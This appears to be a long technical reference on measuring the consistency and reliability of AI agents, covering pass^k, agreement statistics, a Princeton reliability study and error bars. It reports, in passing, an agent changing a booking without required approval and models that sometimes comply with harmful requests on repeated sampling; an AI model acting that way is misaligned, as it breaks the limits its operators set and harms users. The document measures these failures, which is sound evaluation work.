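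The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues publish are mostly higher than the all-20 shares in the table. They use the shortcut, (c/20)^20, because under the counting formula any task with even one failure in 20 scores zero, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. With the shortcut, a task that succeeded 19 times scores 0.36. GPT-5.4's published pass^20 is therefore 30.6%, though it solved only 25.2% of tasks in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its all-20 share, which suggests that Li and colleagues used the counting formula for that model. The all-20 share is safer for comparing models because it is calculated the same way for all of them.

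Technical faults also matter more under a strict measure. Li and colleagues count a server error as a failed trial. If each run had a 1% chance of such an error, a model that never made a mistake would still fail at least one of its 20 runs on 18% of tasks, while its average success rate would fall by only one percentage point. Counting these errors makes sense if users would also encounter them. If the aim is to compare the models, the evaluator should rerun the interrupted trials.

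In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol five times on each of 164 short programming tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93.9% of attempts and GPT-5.6-sol in 93.3%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 88.4% of the tasks all five times, compared with 92.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.4 had been the more dependable of the two on the business tasks, so even the ranking of models may not carry over from one kind of work to another.

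### What dependable success costs

The last two columns of the table show each model's estimated bill for all 10,140 trials divided by its number of successful trials and by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 trials. GPT-5.6-sol has the lowest cost per success, at about 13 cents, but ranks third on cost per all-20 task. GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth on cost per success and second on cost per all-20 task. *ThinkingBox* (2026), a post for Microsoft by Kundu and Milletarì, two of the benchmark's authors, also concludes that the model with the cheapest successful attempts may not be the cheapest source of dependable ones.

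The $6.80 for GPT-5.4 is the total bill of about $870 divided by 128 tasks, so it includes the money spent on tasks that GPT-5.4 failed. Doubling the number of runs would double the bill and probably reduce the number of tasks with no failures. The figure is therefore useful only for comparing models that had the same number of runs.

Li and colleagues based these estimates on public token prices in September 2026 and left out the cost of failures. Including that cost could change which model a company chooses. A run costs about 9 cents with GPT-5.4 and 32 cents with Claude Opus 5. But a company that delegates only the tasks on which it has seen no failures could delegate almost twice as many to Claude Opus 5, and the extra 23 cents per run would be easy to justify for work that takes an employee several minutes.

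Training can increase the number of tasks a model solves every time. Kundu and Milletarì describe a case in which a traveller wants to move from a hotel suite to a cheaper room, which needs a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, with rewards based on the same kind of database check the benchmark uses, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks it solved every time rose from 38 to 107.

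The trained model's average also rose, from 51.7% to 60.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 59.2%, solved 102 tasks every time, so the trained model is about as dependable as a model of similar average performance. The training clearly made the model more useful, but these totals don't separate gains in consistency from gains in ability.

### Choosing k

The pass^k score is the average of p^k across tasks, where p is the probability of success on each task. With a larger k, a task needs a higher p to contribute much to the score. The table shows the value of p at which a task earns half credit, meaning p^k = 0.5.

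| k | p for half credit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 1 in 6 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 1 in 12 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1 in 29 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 1 in 145 |

An evaluator can choose a rough value of k by dividing 0.7 by the failure rate that users would tolerate. A company that could accept one wrong refund in a hundred would need a k of about 70. Sometimes how the agent is used determines k directly. If an agent prepares the same report every night and somebody reviews the results once a month, k = 30 gives the chance of a month without a failure, assuming that the nights are independent.

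For pass@k, k should be the number of attempts that someone can check. G-Pass@k suits systems that run a model several times and take the majority answer. With a threshold just above one half, it gives the chance that most of the runs are right, and when they are, the majority answer is correct.

As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the model never fails, because the score for every other task shrinks towards zero. Getting close to zero can require a large k if the model rarely fails the task. A task with a success rate of p = 0.99 scores 0.82 at k = 20, 0.37 at k = 100 and less than 0.01 at k = 500.

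A test with a limited number of runs overstates the share of tasks that a model can solve every time. A model with a 97% chance of solving a task on each run has a 54% chance of solving it 20 times in a row, so Claude Opus 5 would probably fail at least once on some of the 241 tasks it solved every time if the test were longer. For the same reason, a high pass^4 is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable when it does the same job thousands of times.

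### Ability and consistency in one number

The main objection to pass^k is that a model can score badly either because it often cannot do the work or because it can do the work but does so unpredictably. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3 solved nearly the same share of tasks in all 20 runs, 13.8% and 13.4%. But Claude Opus 4.6 had 222 tasks it never solved, while Kimi-K3 had only 31 and solved most of the others in some runs but not all. pass^20 alone would not show this difference, which affects where someone would start in improving each model.

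(Claude Opus 4.6's consistency may owe something to its settings. In the programming test, its five programs were identical on 122 of the 164 tasks, compared with at most 16 for any of OpenAI's models, and Li and colleagues could not confirm what settings its requests had used.)

Supporters of pass^k can reply that both consistent and occasional failures affect users. A customer with the wrong booking has the same problem whether the agent never understood the policy or misapplied it only that day. The company also needs to know how many kinds of request it can leave to the agent, and pass^k at a suitable k comes close to measuring that.

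This reply justifies using pass^k to decide whether to deploy an agent, but not calling it a measure of consistency. A higher average success rate can raise pass^k without any change in how evenly successes are spread across tasks. A model that fails every task in every run also scores zero, even though it is perfectly consistent.

Dividing by pass@k removes only part of the problem. The ratio leaves out tasks the model never solved, so GPT-6 Astra has the highest ratio in the table although it failed 147 tasks every time. A model that always solved one task and never solved any other would score a perfect 1. The ratio also treats consistent failure and consistent success differently. For a single task at k = 4, it is 0.66 when p = 0.9 but less than 0.001 when p = 0.1, though outcomes are equally predictable in both cases.

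Following individual tasks can show where an improvement comes from. Ganguly and colleagues found that, before training, their smallest model solved 2,379 of the 7,254 problems in some but not all of its four runs. After training, it solved 86.7% of these in every run, along with 96.5% of the problems it had already been solving every time. Nearly all of the rise in pass^4, from 0.641 to 0.917, therefore came from problems the model could already solve occasionally. If Microsoft published the same breakdown for Qwen3.8-27B, readers could tell how much of that model's improvement came from greater consistency.

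### Unit tests are not attempts

The formulas work only if n counts separate attempts at the whole task. In programming benchmarks there is another number that an evaluator could put in its place by mistake: the number of unit tests, the small checks that a program must pass. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show what happens with two imaginary agents that each submit one program. Agent A's program passes 4 of its 10 tests and Agent B's passes 2 of its 5, so both have a test pass rate of 0.40. Treating tests as attempts gives:

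Agent A: pass@5 = 1 − C(6,5)/C(10,5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976

Agent B: pass@5 = 1 − C(3,5)/C(5,5) = 1 − 0/1 = 1.000

Agent B gets a perfect score because it failed only three tests, so any set of five includes at least one pass. But each agent made only one attempt and produced a broken program, so its estimated pass@1 is zero, and estimating pass@5 would require at least four more attempts per agent.

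Jiang and colleagues then simulated three agents, with eight runs on each of ten tasks. The mistaken method gave pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while counting runs gave scores between 0.00 and 0.13. They present the mistake as current practice in evaluating coding agents, but the faulty calculation they examine is in their own software. Chen, Yao and Li and their colleagues all count complete runs. The simulation therefore shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is.

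Jiang and colleagues had the agent Claude Code attempt five repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified once each. On average its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it fully repaired only one of the five programs. They recommend a corrected measure, confusingly named reliability@k. It is ordinary pass@k with runs counted properly, so an agent can score highly by succeeding once in k attempts.

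## Measures of agreement between runs

Agreement measures compare runs with each other, whereas pass^k compares each run with a correct answer. Agreement measures therefore score consistent failure the same as consistent success. They also work on tasks with no answer key, such as requests for advice.

### Identical text and identical answers

The strictest measure is the share of tasks on which all n runs produce identical text. A looser one is the share on which the answers extracted from all n runs match. Atil and colleagues call these the total agreement rates for raw output and for parsed answers. If five runs explain their answers to a multiple-choice question differently but all choose B, they agree only on the second measure.

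Requiring identical text is usually too strict a measure of agreement, because most differences in wording don't matter. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated the same plain and encoded requests with greedy decoding. Between 12% and 58% of the responses were identical, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

Answers are easiest to compare on multiple-choice tests like those in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), where each answer is a single letter. Even there, an evaluator who records only right and wrong misses some of the variation between runs. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared two runs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The runs agreed on right or wrong for 92.2% of questions, but gave the same letter, or both gave none, for only 79.7%. On the 12.5% of questions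 that make up the difference, both runs were wrong, but they gave different letters or only one gave a letter.

### Comparing runs in pairs

A measure that requires all runs to match tends to give a lower score as the evaluator adds runs, as does a count of the tasks solved in every run. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. If five runs give the answers B, B, B, C and D, three of the ten pairs match, so the pairwise agreement is 0.3. Adding runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average.

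For a pass/fail outcome, two independent runs agree if both succeed or both fail, so

expected pairwise agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On a pass/fail task, the expected rate of agreement between pairs of independent runs never falls below 0.5. A model that passes half the time scores 0.5, which could look like moderate consistency to a reader who doesn't know that this is the minimum.

### Correcting for chance

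Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two runs would reach if each gave its usual mix of answers at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model receives the same 100 requests in two runs and refuses 50 each time. It refuses 48 of them in both runs and complies with another 48 in both, so the runs agree on 96% of requests. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used with more than two runs.

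*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa to compare three runs of models labelling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The median kappa was 0.91 when the model and the task design stayed fixed, and 0.76 across different task designs. It was 0.54 between the models' labels and the majority label from human annotators, so high agreement between runs is weak evidence that people would agree with the labels.

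Kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates. Suppose each run refuses 97 of the 100 requests. Both runs refuse 95, both comply with one, and they differ on the other four. They agree on 96%, but chance agreement is now 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, so kappa is only 0.31. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of fallacious arguments, kappa was about 0.3 for two models that produced a fallacy in over 99% of their outputs, while AC1, an alternative less affected by a dominant label, was above 0.95. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), raw agreement was highest in the genres where a single label dominated, even though that dominance lowers alpha. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa for this reason.

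The low kappa in the refusal example is partly an artefact, but it also reflects real disagreement between the runs. The model failed to refuse five requests in at least one run, but only one of those in both. Someone trying to find out which requests are dangerous would learn little from either run alone.

Kappa also distinguishes the two imaginary assistants from the start of this reference, which both succeed 80% of the time. Over many runs, kappa for pass/fail outcomes equals the variance of p across tasks divided by a(1 − a), where a is the average success rate. Kappa is therefore 0 for assistant A, which has the same p on every task, and 1 for assistant B, which either always passes or always fails a given task.

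### Similarity of meaning

Free text needs a looser definition of a match. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) allow any function that scores the similarity of two outputs between 0 and 1, and average the scores over all pairs of runs. This average is a U-statistic. It equals pairwise agreement when the function gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise.

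The function used to compare answers determines which ones count as the same. "The refund was approved" and "The refund was not approved" share four of the five different words they contain, so a word-overlap score would be 0.8 even though the meanings are opposite. "Your money is on its way" means much the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. Evaluators can instead compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or have another model judge whether two answers are equivalent. Raj and colleagues recommend matching the function to the use. Two programs that pass the same tests, for example, should count as equivalent even if they look different.

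### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies agreement measures to everything an agent does, including its actions and costs. The table shows the stability metrics from the paper's set of twelve.

| Metric | Formula | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2c/n − 1)² | 4 successes in 5 runs | 0.36 |
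| Action mix | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence | Same three actions, first two swapped | 1 |
| Action order | 1 − average edit distance, as a share of the longer run | Same three actions, first two swapped | 0.33 |
| Resource consistency | exp(−average coefficient of variation) | Costs of $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6 | 0.37 |
| Robustness ratios | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | Accuracy falls from 60% to 54% | 0.90 |

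Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. It is 1 if the runs always succeed or always fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. It is a rescaled form of pairwise agreement, equal to twice the expected agreement minus one.

To compare action mixes, the evaluator works out what share of each run went to each type of action. Call these shares P and Q for two runs, and their average M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

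JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for runs with identical mixes of action types and 1 for runs with no action type in common. If one run is half searching and half reading and the other is all searching, the divergence is 0.31 and the score is 0.69. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that accompanies the study, takes the square root of the divergence first, which would give the same two runs a score of 0.44. Anyone reproducing the metric needs to say which version they used.

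Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other. Swapping the first two actions in a sequence of three takes two edits, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the study averages it over resources such as money, time and calls to the model.

The robustness ratios cover injected faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. They compare average scores, so an agent that starts failing ten tasks under new conditions but starts passing ten others gets a perfect 1. The ratios are also capped at 1, which discards any improvement, so chance variation can only lower the score.

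An agent's consistency score is the average of its outcome score, its path score (the average of mix and order) and its resource score. Its robustness score is the average of the three ratios. Its predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

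### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

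Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Agents scored higher on action mix than on action order, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret to mean that agents choose similar actions but vary their sequence. Some of this gap is built into the metrics, because any two runs with the same order also have the same mix. With the formulas in the table, the mix score for a pair of runs cannot be lower than the order score. Comparing the order scores with those of randomly shuffled runs would show how much the agents' ordering really varies.

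Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

Most models coped well with injected faults, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate per tool call suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults remain after the retries, so roughly 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

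Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and had a language model judge safety. They accept that other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics, and warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform at their best. A public review on PREreview, written about an earlier version with 14 models, recommended acceptance but questioned the equal weights. A bank might care far more about severe errors than about varying costs. The reviewer also doubted the models' self-reported confidence and the AI judge, and asked whether the metrics are correlated, which would make the overall score count the same property twice.

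### Does outcome consistency depend on accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency isn't. The curve (2p − 1)² bends upwards, so its average over tasks can't be lower than its value at the average success rate:

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81, even if its failures fall on tasks at random. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. Very low accuracy also guarantees a high score, because an agent that nearly always fails is nearly always consistent.

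The published results follow this pattern. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the correlation between outcome consistency and (2a − 1)² is about 0.8. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

Small samples add a second distortion. With n independent runs per task, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

A task with p = 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. Computing pairwise agreement only between different runs, then doubling it and subtracting one, removes this bias. With five runs, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.2 from the published score and dividing by 0.8.

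An evaluator can then correct for accuracy by measuring how far the score lies along the range from its minimum to 1. For pass/fail outcomes, the result is kappa. The table shows both corrections for three agents from the tracker. The final column is approximate because the tracker combines two benchmarks, and an agent's accuracy may differ between them.

| Accuracy | Published outcome consistency | Minimum for that accuracy | After both corrections |
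|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The least accurate agent loses most of its apparent advantage over the middle one. This also matters for the study's findings, because the minimum falls to zero and then rises again as models improve from 20% accuracy to 80%. Outcome consistency could therefore show little progress even if failures were becoming more concentrated on particular tasks. Small models may also look consistent because they fail so often. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

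Predictability also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Some of the rise in overall reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable. They agree that a perfect model would be, but point out that imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as Assistants A and B do. Outcome consistency is a fair way to compare models with the same accuracy, but it is less suitable for models whose accuracy differs widely.

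The original version of the metric had a different fault. It divided the variance of each task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. But a pass/fail result with success rate p always has variance p(1 − p), so the ratio carried no information. Because of how the software estimated variance, every task with mixed results scored zero, whether one of five runs succeeded or three did. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the final paper uses the formula in the table. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint therefore can't be compared with the current ones.

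### Comparing whole paths

Suppose an agent takes a different route after a small change to its task. The change may have caused this, or the agent may vary that much anyway. Raj and colleagues separate the two by collecting several runs under each condition and comparing three average similarities:

MMD² = similarity within original runs + similarity within changed runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

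Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of runs within each of two groups with the similarity between the groups. If runs have a similarity of 0.8 within each group but only 0.5 between groups, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the similarity between groups is also 0.8, the result is zero, meaning the change made no difference that the similarity function can detect.

The function must be a kernel, meaning that it behaves like a measure of closeness between points in some space. Ordinary edit distance doesn't guarantee this, so Raj and colleagues use a global alignment kernel, which adds up the scores of every alignment of two sequences instead of using only the best one.

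The order score can also weight edits by position, since variation while an agent is gathering information is often harmless, but variation near the end may affect the result. In one test, agents had to transform databases whose columns had been shuffled. When late differences counted for more, the order score of an agent using GPT-5-mini rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so its runs had differed mainly at the start. The score of an agent using Kimi-K2 fell from 0.43 to 0.38, which points to more variation in the later steps.

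Raj and colleagues also offer a significance test for whether outputs are perfectly consistent, but it adds little. Perfect consistency means that every pair of runs matches, so a single mismatch disproves it. The amount of difference between runs is more informative than its statistical significance.

Path measures are also only as detailed as the list of actions. If the list contains only the names of tools, a refund of $20 and a refund of $2,000 look the same. Raj and colleagues, who call for finer measures, found runs that called the same tool with the same main arguments and differed only in an optional setting.

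### Refusals that change when the request does not

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when someone sends it again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

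Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature. When only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. These shares would rise with more runs, because a request is counted if even one run gives it a different label.

The choice of label categories also affects measured agreement. The average share of requests with mixed labels was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The labelling model was also inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the labels still differed for nine of those requests.

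The instability was concentrated in requests where the rule is unclear. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered an average of 57% of responses to requests about copyrighted material, compared with 99% for self-harm. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once. In half of these, full compliance took two attempts or fewer on average, so many were requests that the model often answered rather than rare lapses.

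A test with only a few runs per prompt can estimate a model's overall failure rate well and still miss most of the prompts that sometimes fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* compared 5 and 150 responses to each of 5,694 safety prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with 5 responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290.

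Some of these extra failures may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, about 14% of completely safe prompts would receive at least one flag in 150 responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged harmful requests. The share of requests with at least one apparent success was 50% with one grader and 100% with another, which counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text was incoherent.

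In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores on a short safety test could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. The short test used three responses at temperature zero, while the repeated sampling also used higher temperatures, so part of the difference may come from temperature.

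### When variety is useful

Some users want runs to differ. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. An agent that can reach a goal by several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. They therefore suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score when flexibility is more valuable than a predictable, easily audited process.

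Users often want variety in one part of a model's behaviour and stability in another. For example, a support assistant can word its refusal of a third payment extension differently for each customer, as long as it refuses every time. An evaluator would therefore measure agreement on the decision and ignore the wording.

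## How many runs are needed and how certain the result is

A stability score is an estimate from a limited number of runs on a limited number of tasks. Running the same tasks again would give a slightly different score, and so would choosing other tasks of the same kind. More runs of the same tasks reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

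### Uncertainty from runs and from tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs each of M tasks n times and averages the success rates c/n. This average can miss the model's true success rate on such work in two ways:

- On each task, c/n differs from p by luck. The variance of this error is p(1 − p)/n. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over tasks.
- The chosen tasks may be easier or harder than usual. Let V be the variance of p between tasks.

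The luck within a task averages out to zero whatever the task's p is, so the two variances add. Averaging over M independently chosen tasks divides the total by M:

variance of the mean = (V + W/n) / M

Here V is the between-task variance and W/n is the average within-task variance. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. With many tasks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of such tests.

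*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where p, the model's chance of getting a task right, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p between tasks (V) is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same task (W) is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help in a similar case with true-or-false questions. It removes W but pushes every p to 0 or 1, which raises V to 1/4, the same as the original total for a single run.

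For pass/fail outcomes, V + W equals a(1 − a), where a is the average success rate. V's share of this total is kappa, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) calls the intraclass correlation. Assistants A and B both average 80%. If each attempts 100 tasks ten times, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for A and 4 points for B, because B's repeated runs add no information. The same paper suggests at least five runs per task, which in Miller's example would cut the variance by 53%.

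V matters only if the conclusion is meant to cover tasks that were not tested. A company that has listed every job its agent will do can leave V out and make the error as small as it likes by adding runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also leaves V out of its table of required runs. When an agent's overall score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents, and 36 runs of each for a 1-point difference.

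Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to error bars that include only this run-to-run noise. For example, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula above gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. Since the total variance is the sum of the variances from the two sources, the part due to the choice of tasks also has a standard error of 1.5 points. More runs of the same 500 tasks would not reduce that part.

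Wang also recommends calculating run-to-run noise from the results on individual tasks rather than from the spread of a few overall scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the task-level noise estimate had about 500 times less variance.

### Twenty tasks with twenty runs each

A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent tasks gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The two-level calculation, which accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task, gives a standard error of 0.073 and an interval of about 34% to 63%.

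The gap widens with more runs per task. With 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be about 0.011, even though the evaluator would still have used only 20 tasks.

To calculate the standard error correctly, the evaluator works out c/n for each task, takes the standard deviation of those M numbers and divides it by √M. This includes both sources of uncertainty, because the task scores vary with luck as well as difficulty.

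Tasks can also be related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends treating each group of related questions as a cluster when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this made the standard error three times as large.

### Error bars for pass^k

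The counting formula for pass^k averages over every set of k runs. These sets overlap, so their results are not independent. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the estimate for one task from the size of the overlaps:

variance = Σ [C(k,r) × C(n−k,k−r) / C(n,k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The part in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen sets of k runs share exactly r runs. Two such sets contain 2k − r different runs, and both sets count as successes only if all of those runs succeed. The variance for pass@k has the same formula, with 1 − p in place of p.

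With n = 5 and k = 2, two randomly chosen sets of two runs share one run with probability 0.6 and both runs with probability 0.1. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.6(p³ − p⁴) + 0.1(p² − p⁴). Replacing p with the observed 3/5 gives a standard error of 0.27 on an estimate of 0.3, so five runs of one task provide very little information about its pass^2.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the uncertainty. The standard error for a whole benchmark is again the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √M, where each task's score is now its pass^k estimate. When n = k, every task scores 0 or 1. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 45.6% of 507 tasks in all 20 runs, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and Kimi-K3 solved 13.4%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 32.2-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

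### When k is close to n

If k is almost as large as n, one failure can greatly change the estimate for a task. Suppose p is 0.8, so the true pass^8 is 0.168, and the evaluator makes ten runs. The table shows what the evaluator might see.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | pass^8 by counting | pass^8 by the shortcut (c/n)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
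| 8 | 30% | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0 | 0.06 or less |

Over all possible results, the counting estimate averages 16.8%, which is the true value, while the shortcut averages 28.7%. The shortcut is closer for the most likely result, 8 successes in 10 runs. It gives 0.8^8, which is exactly the true value, while counting gives 2.2% because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs avoids both failures.

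The shortcut (c/n)^k overestimates pass^k because the curve p^k bends upwards. An extra success raises (c/n)^k by more than an extra failure lowers it, so the errors don't cancel. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an online tutorial, nevertheless gives the shortcut as the formula for pass^k.

The counting estimate does not have the shortcut's bias of 0.12, but its standard error for a single task is 0.30 with ten runs and 0.18 with 20. Averaging over 100 similar tasks with ten runs each lowers the standard error to 0.03 but does not reduce the shortcut's bias.

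### When k is larger than n

The counting formula cannot estimate pass^20, the probability that 20 runs all succeed, from ten runs, because ten runs contain no set of 20. Without a further assumption, no other formula based on the number of successes can give an unbiased estimate either. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the expected value of any such formula over n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so it cannot equal p^k for every p when k is larger than n.

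In practice, a small number of runs also reveals little about reliability over many more. A task with a success probability of p = 0.99 per run passes ten runs in a row 90% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 does so 99% of the time. Ten clean runs therefore do little to distinguish the two tasks, although their chances of passing 100 runs in a row (pass^100) are 0.37 and 0.90. Extrapolating to more runs, or to attacks with a larger budget, requires an assumption about how p varies.

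### Perfect records

When a task succeeds in every run, putting c/n = 1 into the variance formulas gives a standard error of zero. As Milletarì and Kundu note, this doesn't establish that p is 1. The evaluator can instead ask how high the failure rate could be before a record with no failures became very unlikely.

If the failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

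(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 5, this gives f = 1 − 0.549, or 45%. A model that fails almost half the time would still pass five runs in a row about once in 20 tests. To find how many clean runs it takes to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, we solve the same equation for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The evaluator therefore needs 2,995 clean runs. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f when f is small, the upper limit after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, which is called the "rule of three".

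| Clean runs | Failure rate could be as high as | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the requirement from 2,995 runs to about 4,740. The evaluator cannot avoid this by restarting the count after a failure, because even a model that fails more often than 1 in 1,000 would eventually complete 2,995 runs in a row without failing.

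The limit also depends on how the runs are spread across tasks. Suppose a model passes all 30 runs on each of 100 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs. At 95% confidence, its average failure rate across those 100 tasks is below 1 in 1,000. For any single task, the limit based on its 30 runs alone is 9.5%. The model might also always fail on some unusual kind of task, and up to 3% of all tasks could be of that kind without any appearing among the 100.

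Records with a few failures need care too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, on simulated results with known success rates. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With 100 pass/fail results, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, also gave intervals that missed the true rate too often.

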